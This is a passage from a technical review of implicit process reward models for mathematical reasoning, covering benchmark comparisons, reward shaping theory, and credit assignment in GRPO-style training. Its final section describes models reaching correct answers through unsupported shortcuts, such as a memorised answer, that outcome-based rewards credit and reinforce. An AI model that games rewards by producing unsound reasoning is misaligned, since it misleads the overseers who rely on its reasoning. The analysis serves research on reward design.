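The other main comparison comes from *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which trained all but one of the models below on Math-Shepherd's dataset. LCA is the paper's own method. PQM learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error occurred. OmegaPRM gets its step labels from a tree search on the same problems.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
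|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The implicit PRM beats Math-Shepherd here by 9.1 and 4.7 points, although it did worse at best-of-N in the same paper. The comparison favours the implicit PRM in that its threshold was chosen to give the best F1 on the MATH subset, while Math-Shepherd's classifier had no tuned threshold. Tuning could matter a lot for a scorer that rarely flags anything. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the same dataset that accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones.

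The released EurusPRM models, also implicit, score 31.2 and 31.3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no reward training, scores 32.6 when prompted to find the error. None of the implicit PRMs in these comparisons has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the gap, which narrows from Gao and colleagues' 0.6B model to their 8B model, would keep narrowing in larger models.

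LCA shows that outcome labels can support better error detection than the standard implicit PRM achieves. It estimates the probability p_t that each prefix contains an error, and predicts failure of the whole answer from a weighted average of these estimates, with weights proportional to exp(p_t/α). Prefixes with higher estimates count for more, but every prefix keeps some weight, which prevents the collapse into an ORM described above. α was 1 in the main experiments, a value again chosen on the MATH subset of ProcessBench.

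In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, LCA used labels based on whether human annotators had found any error in each solution, instead of whether the final answer was right. With α at 0.2, LCA came close to a model trained on the annotators' step labels. Labels for whole solutions may therefore be enough to locate errors if they accurately reflect whether the reasoning is correct. Final-answer correctness is a poorer label because faulty steps can still lead to a correct answer.

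Outcome-based training still trails training on human step labels. Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on human step labels, also starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 56.5. Their PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 40.1, despite having more than three times as many examples. They attribute the difference to what the labels measure. Human annotators judged whether each step was correct, as ProcessBench does, while continuation labels measure the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer.

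IPVRM also learns the chance of eventual success, so better training of its prefix scores would not remove this mismatch. The problem is probably worse for newer reasoning models that check and revise their work. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that in such long solutions, checking individual steps can locate the failure at a different step than using continuations does.

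These differences hardly show up in best-of-N results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the PRM trained on human labels was less accurate at choosing among eight answers (64.9%) than the one trained on continuations (65.9%). *PRMBench* compared seven PRMs, none of them implicit, and found almost no relation between their best-of-8 accuracy and their step-level scores (a rank correlation of −0.05). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports best-of-8 averages of 60.1% and 60.0% for implicit PRMs and 60.0% to 60.8% for PRMs trained on step labels. Its own 14B model, trained without correctness labels, also got 60.1% but averaged only about 48 on ProcessBench. The paper concludes that a PRM can be useful for choosing answers and for reinforcement learning without locating errors perfectly.

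### Can a single token carry credit?

Gao and colleagues also tested IPVRM's scores for single tokens. They cut Qwen3-0.6B's solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, added each of the five most probable next tokens at each cut, and had the model finish the solution once from each of the 2,500 resulting prefixes. The prefix's accumulated score predicted success moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.64, but the added token's score barely correlated with the outcome (0.02).

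A correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero with 2,500 samples, but the test was also very hard. The fine-tuned model solves about a third of these problems, so a single outcome is mostly luck. If one token typically changed the chance of success by five percentage points, even perfect token scores would correlate with single outcomes at only about 0.1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the token score is a local training signal rather than an estimate of the final return.

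He and Li calculate how many continuations a better test would need. To find out whether a change Δ in the chance of success is positive or negative, with an error probability of at most α, it is enough to sample

N = (2/Δ²) log(2/α)

continuations from each of the two states. The false identity in the cosine problem lowers the chance of success by 0.6, so with α = 0.05, 21 continuations before it and 21 after it are enough. If the same drop were spread evenly over twelve tokens, each would account for 0.05, and the formula would require about 2,950 continuations on each side of every token. The requirement grows with the square of the number of tokens. He and Li note that this applies only when credit is spread out, since a single decisive token can also carry most of a step's effect.

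Their other objection to token credit, which would remain even with unlimited sampling, is that the way a program divides text into tokens is arbitrary. The word "indivisible" can be one token or several, and "but" has different tokens depending on capitals, spaces and punctuation. Dividing a step into more tokens changes the number of credits and the size of each. The return of the whole step stays the same however the text is divided, because it is the value after the step minus the value before it.

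That invariance assumes that both ways of cutting the text lead to the same final state, which is only approximately true for a model that reads tokens. It is also a property of the step's return, and a log-ratio doesn't automatically have it. Adding up the token log-ratios in a step avoids having to divide the step's credit among its tokens, but the sum still depends on the probability of that exact token sequence. In its experiments, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* put a separator between steps for the other PRMs but not for the implicit one, because the extra tokens would have changed the implicit scores.

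He and Li also measured how well a log-ratio between two models tracks a step's estimated return. They compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a stronger model, with the Qwen3-1.7B model that generated the solutions, and averaged the log-ratio over the step's tokens. Its correlation with the estimated return was +0.109 in failed solutions and −0.092 in successful ones. A simpler signal, the change in the 1.7B model's probability for the known correct answer, reached 0.211 and 0.246. This isn't a direct test of implicit rewards, because the stronger model had not learned from outcomes on these problems in the way an implicit PRM does. But it does show that the log-ratio between a stronger model and a weaker one can be a poor guide to whether a step helped.

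### Using the scores on tokens that the policy did not choose

Gao and colleagues nevertheless use token scores in reinforcement learning. One pass through a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so log-ratios are also available for tokens that the policy considered but didn't write. Their method, Distribution-Level RL (DistRL), combines two updates:

- For the token that the policy wrote, the advantage is GRPO's outcome advantage plus a discounted sum of IPVRM's scores for that token and the later ones.
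- For every token to which the policy gave a probability of at least 10%, the advantage is β log(π_φ/π_old), where π_old is the policy that wrote the current answers. This update has a weight of 0.1.

The second update usually adds few alternatives. In a sample of Qwen3-0.6B's answers, an average of 1.33 tokens per position passed the 10% threshold, so most positions had only one such token.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

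| Base model | GRPO, outcome only | REINFORCE with Q-RM | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 13.7 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

DistRL with IPVRM had the highest average on all four base models, ahead of PRIME on each. Adding IPVRM to GRPO accounted for most of the gain on three of them, while the update to alternative tokens added 0.1 to 1.4 points. With Qwen3-0.6B, the choice of reference model mattered more than that update. When Gao and colleagues replaced π_old with the original fine-tuned model, DistRL's average fell from 16.7% to 15.2%.

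Gao and colleagues say in their abstract that DistRL brings limited gains with unreliable implicit rewards but consistent gains with IPVRM, but their results don't show this contrast. With Qwen3-0.6B, switching from GRPO to DistRL added 1.4 points when the rewards came from the standard implicit PRM and 0.4 when they came from IPVRM. With Llama-3.2-1B, it added 0.2 and 0.1.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from locating errors better. With DistRL and Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the standard implicit PRM with IPVRM raised average accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%. Balancing right and wrong answers when updating the scorer raised it further, to 16.7%, so balancing contributed almost twice as much as the new reward model. Q-RM had nearly the same ProcessBench score as IPVRM on this base model, but training with it gave worse results than GRPO with no step rewards. That run used a different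 algorithm and a scorer that was not updated during training, either of which could have worsened the results.

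## How do implicit reward models cope with changed wording and new subjects?

The implicit models that Gao and colleagues trained did poorly on ProcessBench, where the solutions had an unfamiliar format. Researchers had already seen a related weakness in models trained on preferences. They used a simpler test, which checks whether a model scores the preferred answer to a prompt above the rejected one.

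In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) built an explicit reward model and a DPO model from each of three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). The DPO model scored answers by their log-ratios. They trained each kind on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

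Implicit and explicit reward models scored almost the same on familiar data, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% across the nine combinations of model and training set. On unfamiliar datasets, the implicit models averaged 63.5% and the explicit ones 66.3%, and the explicit model scored higher in all nine combinations. The largest gap on any unfamiliar dataset was 7 points.

There were exceptions. After training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the implicit version of Gemma-2B got 73.6% on a set of reasoning pairs and the explicit version got 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback instead, the implicit version got 71.7% and the explicit version got 83.0%.

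The gap also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new answers from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, then ran two more rounds of DPO on those labels. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

An explicit reward model also outperformed an implicit one on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). The benchmark has four answers to each request in different styles, and prompts that each make one style the right choice. The explicit Tulu 3 reward model picked the better of two answers 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model with the same 8B backbone. Both were released models that were not trained under matched conditions, and the benchmark rewords the prompts but not the answers.

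### Does a model have to generate what it judges?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit model doesn't need to learn to solve problems in order to recognise solutions. This counters one proposed explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job than an explicit model, which only has to recognise solutions. The implicit model's job seemed harder because raising an answer's score means raising the probability of writing it.

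The proof uses the optimal policy from the earlier derivation, with a reward of δ for every correct answer and 0 for the rest. Every correct answer then scores exactly δ more than every incorrect answer to the same problem, so the ranking is perfect. But the policy's chance of writing a correct answer is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that factor is about 148. If the reference model solved a problem once in a billion attempts, the policy would rank answers to it perfectly but solve it at most about once in seven million attempts.

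The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment on recognising Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs with ten points each, pairing a valid route with an invalid one.

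On 200 new graphs, the implicit model chose the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. But when the implicit model generated one route for each training and test graph, none was valid. If a graph has only one valid route, random guessing would find it about once in 181,000 attempts, so the model's chance of generating one may have improved a good deal, but not enough to be useful.

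### What one training step does

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how each kind of model learns from a pair of answers. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden representation h. An explicit model's reward is the product u·h, where u is a trained list of weights. Suppose that training changes only these weights. After one step on a pair with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the reward of some other answer y changes by

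Δr(y) = ηg · h(y)·[h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)],

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair badly. The words of y matter only through its representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains as well.

In an implicit model, the step acts on the probabilities of particular tokens. The general formula compares every token of y with every token of the training answers. For answers of one token to the same prompt, it reduces to

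Δr(y) = c · [1(y = y⁺) − 1(y = y⁻) + π(y⁻) − π(y⁺)],

where c is a positive constant, π is the model's current probability for a token, and 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and "yes" is preferred to "no" in training. Suppose also that the explicit model represents words of agreement as +1 and words of disagreement as −1. The table shows the resulting changes, leaving out the positive constants.

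| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.9 | +2 |
| certainly | 0.2 | −0.1 | +2 |
| no | 0.3 | −1.1 | −2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.1 | −2 |

In the implicit model, "certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as "yes", because raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words. It loses exactly as much as "never", so the training step doesn't help the model distinguish "certainly" from "never". Razin and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training if each answer is a single token and the representations stay fixed. The implicit model then scores exactly 50% on pairs of words that never appeared as training answers, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the words' representations separate good answers from bad.

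In longer answers, a training step can raise or lower a token's probability. It tends to fall when training raises the probability of a different token that is likely under the model in a similar context, as synonyms often are.

### A sentence and its paraphrase

To test this with full sentences, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer agreement with a statement, this time updating all of each model's weights, not just the last layer. The preferred answers included "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: no". The test used paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

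Both kinds of model ranked the original sentences perfectly, including for new statements. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models chose correctly only about 2% of the time.

That is much worse than guessing, so unfamiliar words can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that two of the four rejected training sentences began with "My", as did both paraphrases that expressed agreement. A model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" at the start of an answer would give those paraphrases lower scores. This would be a clear case of relying on surface wording, but with only two paraphrases on each side, the 2% is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

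### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

The main experiment used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

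The tests on new subjects used mathematics and code pairs from the RewardBench benchmark and mathematics pairs from the RewardMATH dataset. The table shows average accuracy in percent, then the percentage of the 18 matched comparisons that each kind of reward model won. Accuracies within one point of each other counted as a tie.

| Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
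|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 22.2 | 0 | 77.8 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 22.2 | 38.9 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0 | 27.8 | 72.2 |

The explicit models did better on all the chat data, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Implicit models therefore don't always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the implicit models' advantage on new subjects to future work.

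The chat results also support the token explanation less than the win rates suggest. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit models' scores by 6.7. Translation into French replaces nearly every word, yet it lowered the implicit models' scores by only 3.0 points, compared with 10.7 for the explicit models. The implicit models did worse on reworded answers mainly because they were already 10.6 points behind on the original ones.

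Razin and colleagues reply that the ordinary test set already changes the wording, since its answers are similar in kind to the training answers but use different words. That is reasonable, but Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 2.7 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They trained on roughly 100,000 examples, while Razin and colleagues used 2,000, so the smaller training set may explain much of the larger gap that Razin and colleagues found. The two papers also used different models and settings.

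Tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not support two other explanations. An implicit score depends on representations from the middle of an answer, while an ordinary explicit model uses only the final one, but averaging over all the representations in the explicit model did not change the pattern. Removing the reference model from the implicit score did not change it either.

A third kind of reward model is asked whether an answer is correct, and the probability that it replies "Yes" is the reward. On the paraphrased and translated answers, this model averaged 66.6%, about the same as the ordinary explicit model (66.5%) and well above the implicit one (60.2%). Token probabilities can therefore make a robust reward, and the implicit model's weakness seems to come from scoring the probability of the answer's own words.

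### Training on mathematics

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset closer to the usual setting for process rewards. Both kinds of model got about 97% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models got 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

The implicit models had reached 73.7% on the same pairs after training on general chat. Training on mathematics instead made them 22 points worse at judging mathematics from another source. They had probably learned features that separated right from wrong solutions in RewardMATH but not elsewhere. Razin and colleagues classify this as a change of wording because the subject is the same. But the two datasets contain different problems and solutions, so wording may not be the only difference that matters.

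The implicit models again scored higher on code, 74.0% to 60.4%. On the chat data, both kinds scored below 50%, so the near-ties show only that neither learned anything useful about chat from mathematics.

### From whole answers to steps

All these experiments scored complete answers, and Razin and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate steps to future work. Applying their findings to implicit process rewards is therefore an inference.

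The problem probably carries over to step scores, because a step's score is a sum of the same token log-ratios. A valid step in unusual notation could score badly because the training answers expressed it differently. A step also has fewer tokens than an answer, so errors in individual token scores are less likely to average out. The cross-entropy loss for single answers doesn't avoid the problem, because it also acts on particular tokens.

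Gao and colleagues cite both papers to explain their own ProcessBench results, but none of these experiments tested whether rewording a single step without changing its meaning changes that step's score.

The risk should be lower for a scorer that is continually trained on the policy's latest answers, as in PRIME, than for one that is frozen or scores another model's solutions.

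## Do the rewards add process information or spread the outcome over the steps?

Changes in wording and format can make step scores inaccurate. But even if the scores were perfect, we would still need to know what they measure. Three claims about implicit process rewards are easy to confuse:

- The step rewards of an answer add up to its outcome reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt.
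- They show which partial answers tend to end correctly.
- They show which steps are valid reasoning.

The step rewards sum to the outcome reward by construction, and a model trained on enough answers can learn which prefixes tend to succeed. The step rewards still don't measure validity, because an invalid step can raise the chance of success and a valid one can lower it.

### Step rewards that add up to the outcome

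Step rewards can add up to the correct total and still divide the credit badly among the steps. Log-ratios must give a shared prefix the same score in every answer that begins with it, but this isn't enough to identify the step at which an answer earned its reward.

In the two-token example, the correct answer, AA, received a reward of 1 at the end. Suppose instead that an opening A receives 0.5, and the token after it receives 0.5 if it is an A or −0.5 if it is a B. The total is still 1 for AA and 0 for every other answer. The optimal policy depends only on these totals, so the log-ratios for AA are still +0.263 and +0.380.

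Rafailov and colleagues call such reward functions equivalent and show that they lead to the same preferences between answers. So we can't tell from labels on complete answers whether the teacher valued particular steps or only the result.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards an agent can receive without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. If moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra

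F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

the best policy stays the same, however badly chosen Φ is.

For text, this is because the intermediate potentials cancel when we add up the extra rewards along an answer, as the values V∗ do in DPO. If finished answers have zero potential, the sum is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance of success, and it is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.7 after a good first step. In one answer it then rises to 0.9 and the answer ends correctly, while in another it falls to 0.1 and the answer ends wrongly. With the final grade included in the last step, the right answer's step rewards are +0.2, +0.2 and +0.1, and the wrong answer's are +0.2, −0.6 and −0.1. The totals are +0.5 and −0.5, which differ by 1, the same as the difference between the grades.

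Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the environment, though rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless. In a classic failure, an agent gets a bonus for progress but no penalty for going back, so it keeps moving in a loop to collect the bonus. A language model that earned 0.1 for every line of checking could keep checking forever. With potential differences, a line that leaves the potential unchanged earns no extra reward.

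Ideal implicit rewards are potential-based shaping rewards, with V∗ as the potential. They can speed up learning without changing what counts as success. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, adding these rewards produces the same updates as starting from Q-values that already include the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start, but the learner has to correct for a bad one. This is only an analogy for GRPO, which doesn't learn Q-values.

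### When the learned values are wrong

The theorem's guarantee covers a learner that credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. In the two-token example, the reference model succeeds 25% of the time from the prompt, 50% after an opening A and never after an opening B. Suppose an inaccurate scorer correctly estimates the chance of success at 25% from the prompt, but puts it at 20% after A and 80% after B. If a learner adds up the final grade and all later extra rewards, the scorer's errors cancel, so an opening A still gets an average credit of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, and an opening B gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

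If the learner instead credits each token only with its own change in value, A gets 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 and B gets 0.8 − 0.25 = +0.55. Training would then favour the opening that can never succeed. The agent method iStar is partly exposed to this kind of error because it gives each message only its own step reward, though it also adds the usual credit for the final result.

When the errors cancel, the step rewards therefore act only as a baseline. To get more from them, a method has to rely on the individual scores, which means giving up the protection from errors.

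The theorem does not cover PRIME, because PRIME's learned total differs between answers. But a wrong answer can earn more than a right one only if its learned total exceeds the right answer's by more than 1, because the right answer's grade is 1 higher.

### Why advantages work and Q-values can mislead

Using advantages as rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy μ, even a bad one, can serve as a process reward. The expected sum of μ's advantages under another policy π is J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected total reward. J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy that maximises the expected sum of advantages also maximises the expected total reward.

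Q-values don't have this property, as a two-step example from the paper shows. An agent first goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then makes a good or a bad move. The good and bad moves earn 1 and 0 on the left, and 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. The policy μ goes left and always makes the bad move. The table compares each route's true reward with the sum of μ's Q-values and the sum of its advantages.

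| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad move | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good move | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |
| Right, bad move | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses a third of the available reward. Summing Q-values counts the same expected future reward twice, once when the agent goes right and again when it makes its move. Jia and colleagues conclude that it is theoretically incorrect to use Q-values in place of rewards, as some methods for language models do. This objection doesn't apply to using Q-values to rank finished answers, as in best-of-N.

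The advantages also have to be added up over the steps. Going right has an advantage of 0.5 and going left has 0, because μ would waste the opportunity on the left. A learner that compared only these two numbers would choose the wrong direction. The optimal policy's advantages avoid this problem. An ideal log-ratio is one of these advantages, but trained scorers are rarely ideal.

### Learning which prefixes succeed

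A single answer's outcome can't show which of its steps helped, but comparing the outcomes of several answers that begin differently can, if some of them share each opening. Even plain GRPO uses this information. Suppose it samples the two-step answers AA, AB, BA and BB once each, and only AA is correct. AA gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so answers that open with A average +0.58 and those that open with B average −0.58. The update therefore favours the better opening, even though GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

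Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a formal version of this observation in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They show that GRPO's loss equals the loss of a method that scores each shared prefix by the average reward of the sampled answers that begin with it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5B reasoning model on mathematics to measure how often answers share a prefix. With six answers per problem, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared prefix, and with 36 answers, none of 1,100 did. But a single shared token counts as a prefix, and once an answer differs from all the others, its remaining tokens get credit only from its own result. The shared portion grew during training as the model's answers became more alike.

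They also propose dividing each token's loss by the number of answers that share it, so that common prefixes don't dominate the update. In training without a drift penalty, the 1.5B model averaged 55.8% on five benchmarks with this change, compared with 48.4% under ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO was a weak baseline, because the model had scored 51.8% before training. Counting a common prefix more often is correct if the aim is to increase the average reward, so the gain may come from more varied exploration instead of better credit.

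An implicit PRM can get more information about steps than GRPO because it can learn from prefixes that are similar but not identical, including prefixes from other problems. The credit for a step in one answer can therefore reflect the outcomes of thousands of other answers, but it adds no information beyond those outcomes.

### Good policies from wrong step rewards

Jia and colleagues also ask how much a learner loses by seeing only total rewards. They consider a fixed set of n runs with H steps each. The learner fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes these rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a given policy is at most a constant times

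H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n ).

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the policy reaches some state and action more often than the policy that collected the data. If runs become twice as long, the bound requires eight times as many of them. The required number of runs therefore grows polynomially with their length rather than exponentially.

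The result is surprising because errors on different steps can cancel. Suppose two possible steps into a state have rewards of 0.1 and 0.3, and two possible steps out have rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. A fit that assigns 0.3 and 0.5 to the steps in and 0 and 0.4 to the steps out gives the correct total for all four paths through the state, although every step reward is off by 0.2.

This error doesn't affect the choice of route. The routes all pass through the same state, so the error on the way in has to be the same for each of them, and the error on the way out has to cancel it. The error amounts to a potential of 0.2 at that state, which by Ng and colleagues' theorem can't change the best policy. Jia and colleagues' guarantee therefore concerns the value of policies and doesn't ensure that any recovered step reward is correct.

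The guarantee is also weaker for language models. Jia and colleagues point out, in discussing DPO, that a token-level state contains all the text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, so covering the states means covering whole answers. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely, that answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely, and C is at least that large. Learning from true step rewards has the same coverage problem, so learning from outcomes may still be no worse, but neither bound then guarantees much in practice.

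Reinforcement learning also collects new data during training, which the guarantee for fixed data doesn't cover. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that outcomes can still be enough if the environment has good coverage. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features. A learner given step rewards needs a number of runs that grows roughly with d², while one given only outcomes needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Step rewards can therefore contain information that takes many more runs to recover from outcomes, though this is a worst case and doesn't show that mathematics or coding tasks are like that.

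### How much credit there is to divide

Let V be the policy's chance of ending correctly from the current prefix, and p its chance at the prompt. Each token changes V by some amount δ. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, base their method on two facts about these changes:

Σ δ_t = R − p

Σ E[δ_t²] = p(1 − p).

The first holds because V starts at p and ends at the outcome R, which is 1 or 0. The second holds because the changes average zero from any prefix and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of R.

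An answer to a problem with p = 0.5 might involve two decisions. The first moves the chance of success to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and the second settles the result.

| Chance of success | Probability of this path | Changes | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.8 → 1 | 0.4 | +0.3, +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 → 0.8 → 0 | 0.1 | +0.3, −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 → 0.2 → 1 | 0.1 | −0.3, +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.73 |
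| 0.5 → 0.2 → 0 | 0.4 | −0.3, −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.13 |

The changes add up to +0.5 in every right answer and −0.5 in every wrong one. The sums of their squares average 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.25, which is p(1 − p). This equality holds only on average over the answers to a prompt, since no single row here has a sum of squares of 0.25.

The total variance of 0.25 doesn't depend on the response's length. If 1,000 tokens shared it equally, a typical token would change the chance of success by only 0.016. By He and Li's formula, about 29,500 continuations from just before the token and as many from just after it would be enough to tell whether such a change was positive or negative. If one decision settled the outcome, it would change the chance of success by 0.5, which is easy to detect. Token-level credit is therefore more feasible when the outcome depends on a few decisions.

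The rewards seem quite concentrated. A token can matter only if the policy might have written a different one. If the policy gives its top choice a 99% probability, the variance at that position can't exceed 0.01. Zhao, Xie and colleagues ranked the tokens in Qwen3-8B-Base's answers from most to least uncertain. The probability that two independent draws of the next token would differ halved with every 11% of the ranking in right answers and every 15.5% in wrong ones.

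CreditFilter uses this pattern to give uncertain tokens more of the answer's credit. It has no step scorer, and every token keeps the sign of the answer's overall advantage. Even so, it beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by 7.7 points on MATH-500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025, averaged over three runs. Part of the gain came from giving less weight to right answers on easy problems. Removing that feature lowered scores by 3 to 8 points.

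So spreading the outcome more sensibly can produce a large improvement without judging whether any step was good. A gain from token-level rewards is therefore weak evidence that they identify good steps. A useful control would compare these rewards with weights based only on the policy's uncertainty.

### A memorised answer

Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a competition problem from its training data. It sets the problem up correctly, writes the answer without deriving it, and copies it into the final line. The table shows the chance of success before and after each step, and the last column is the log of the after-to-before ratio. This log equals the implicit reward (with β = 1) if the trained model behaves like the reference model conditioned on success.

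| Step | Before | After | Change | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| States the memorised answer | 0.40 | 0.95 | +0.55 | +0.87 |
| Copies it into the final line | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | | | +0.65 | +1.05 |

The unsupported statement gets 85% of the credit measured by changes in probability, and 82% measured by log-ratios. The statement made a correct result much more likely, so its high score is not a scorer error, and more data and better training would confirm it. A full and valid proof written after the statement could have raised the chance of success by at most 0.05.

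A valid step can also lose credit. Suppose a model chooses a sound general method that it often applies incorrectly, and its chance of success falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The step gets a negative score even though a mathematician would accept it. That score is useful for helping this model get more answers right, but misleading as a measure of whether the reasoning is valid.

This matters to the safety argument for process rewards. Lightman and colleagues wanted to reward "a human-endorsed chain-of-thought", and they cite work showing that models trained on outcomes often reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning. A human labeller could mark the unsupported statement as unreasonable, but training an implicit reward on final answers doesn't teach it to do the same.

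One reply is that invalid steps usually do make a correct final answer less likely. Lightman and colleagues note that one logical error can derail a much longer solution, and the false identity in the cosine problem is an example. When an answer is hard to guess and the model has not seen it before, a wrong step should lower the chance of success unless the model later corrects it or a second mistake cancels it out. In such cases, a drop in prefix value is a reasonable warning sign of an error.

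The reply is less convincing on the hardest problems. In the ProcessBench annotations, solutions with a correct final answer contained faulty steps far more often on Omni-MATH than on MATH. The standard implicit PRM that Gao and colleagues trained from Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 of 31.0 on the MATH subset and 18.8 on Omni-MATH. Harder reasoning is also harder to judge, so we can't attribute this drop to misleading outcomes alone.

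Training may weaken the link further, because a policy that learns from these rewards will tend to repeat whatever raised its chance of success, including shortcuts. The shaping theorem implies that an ideal implicit reward can't change which policy is best, so it can't train a model to use a sound derivation rather than a shortcut that succeeds just as often. A reward that did so would have to change the goal, and it would need information that final answers don't contain.

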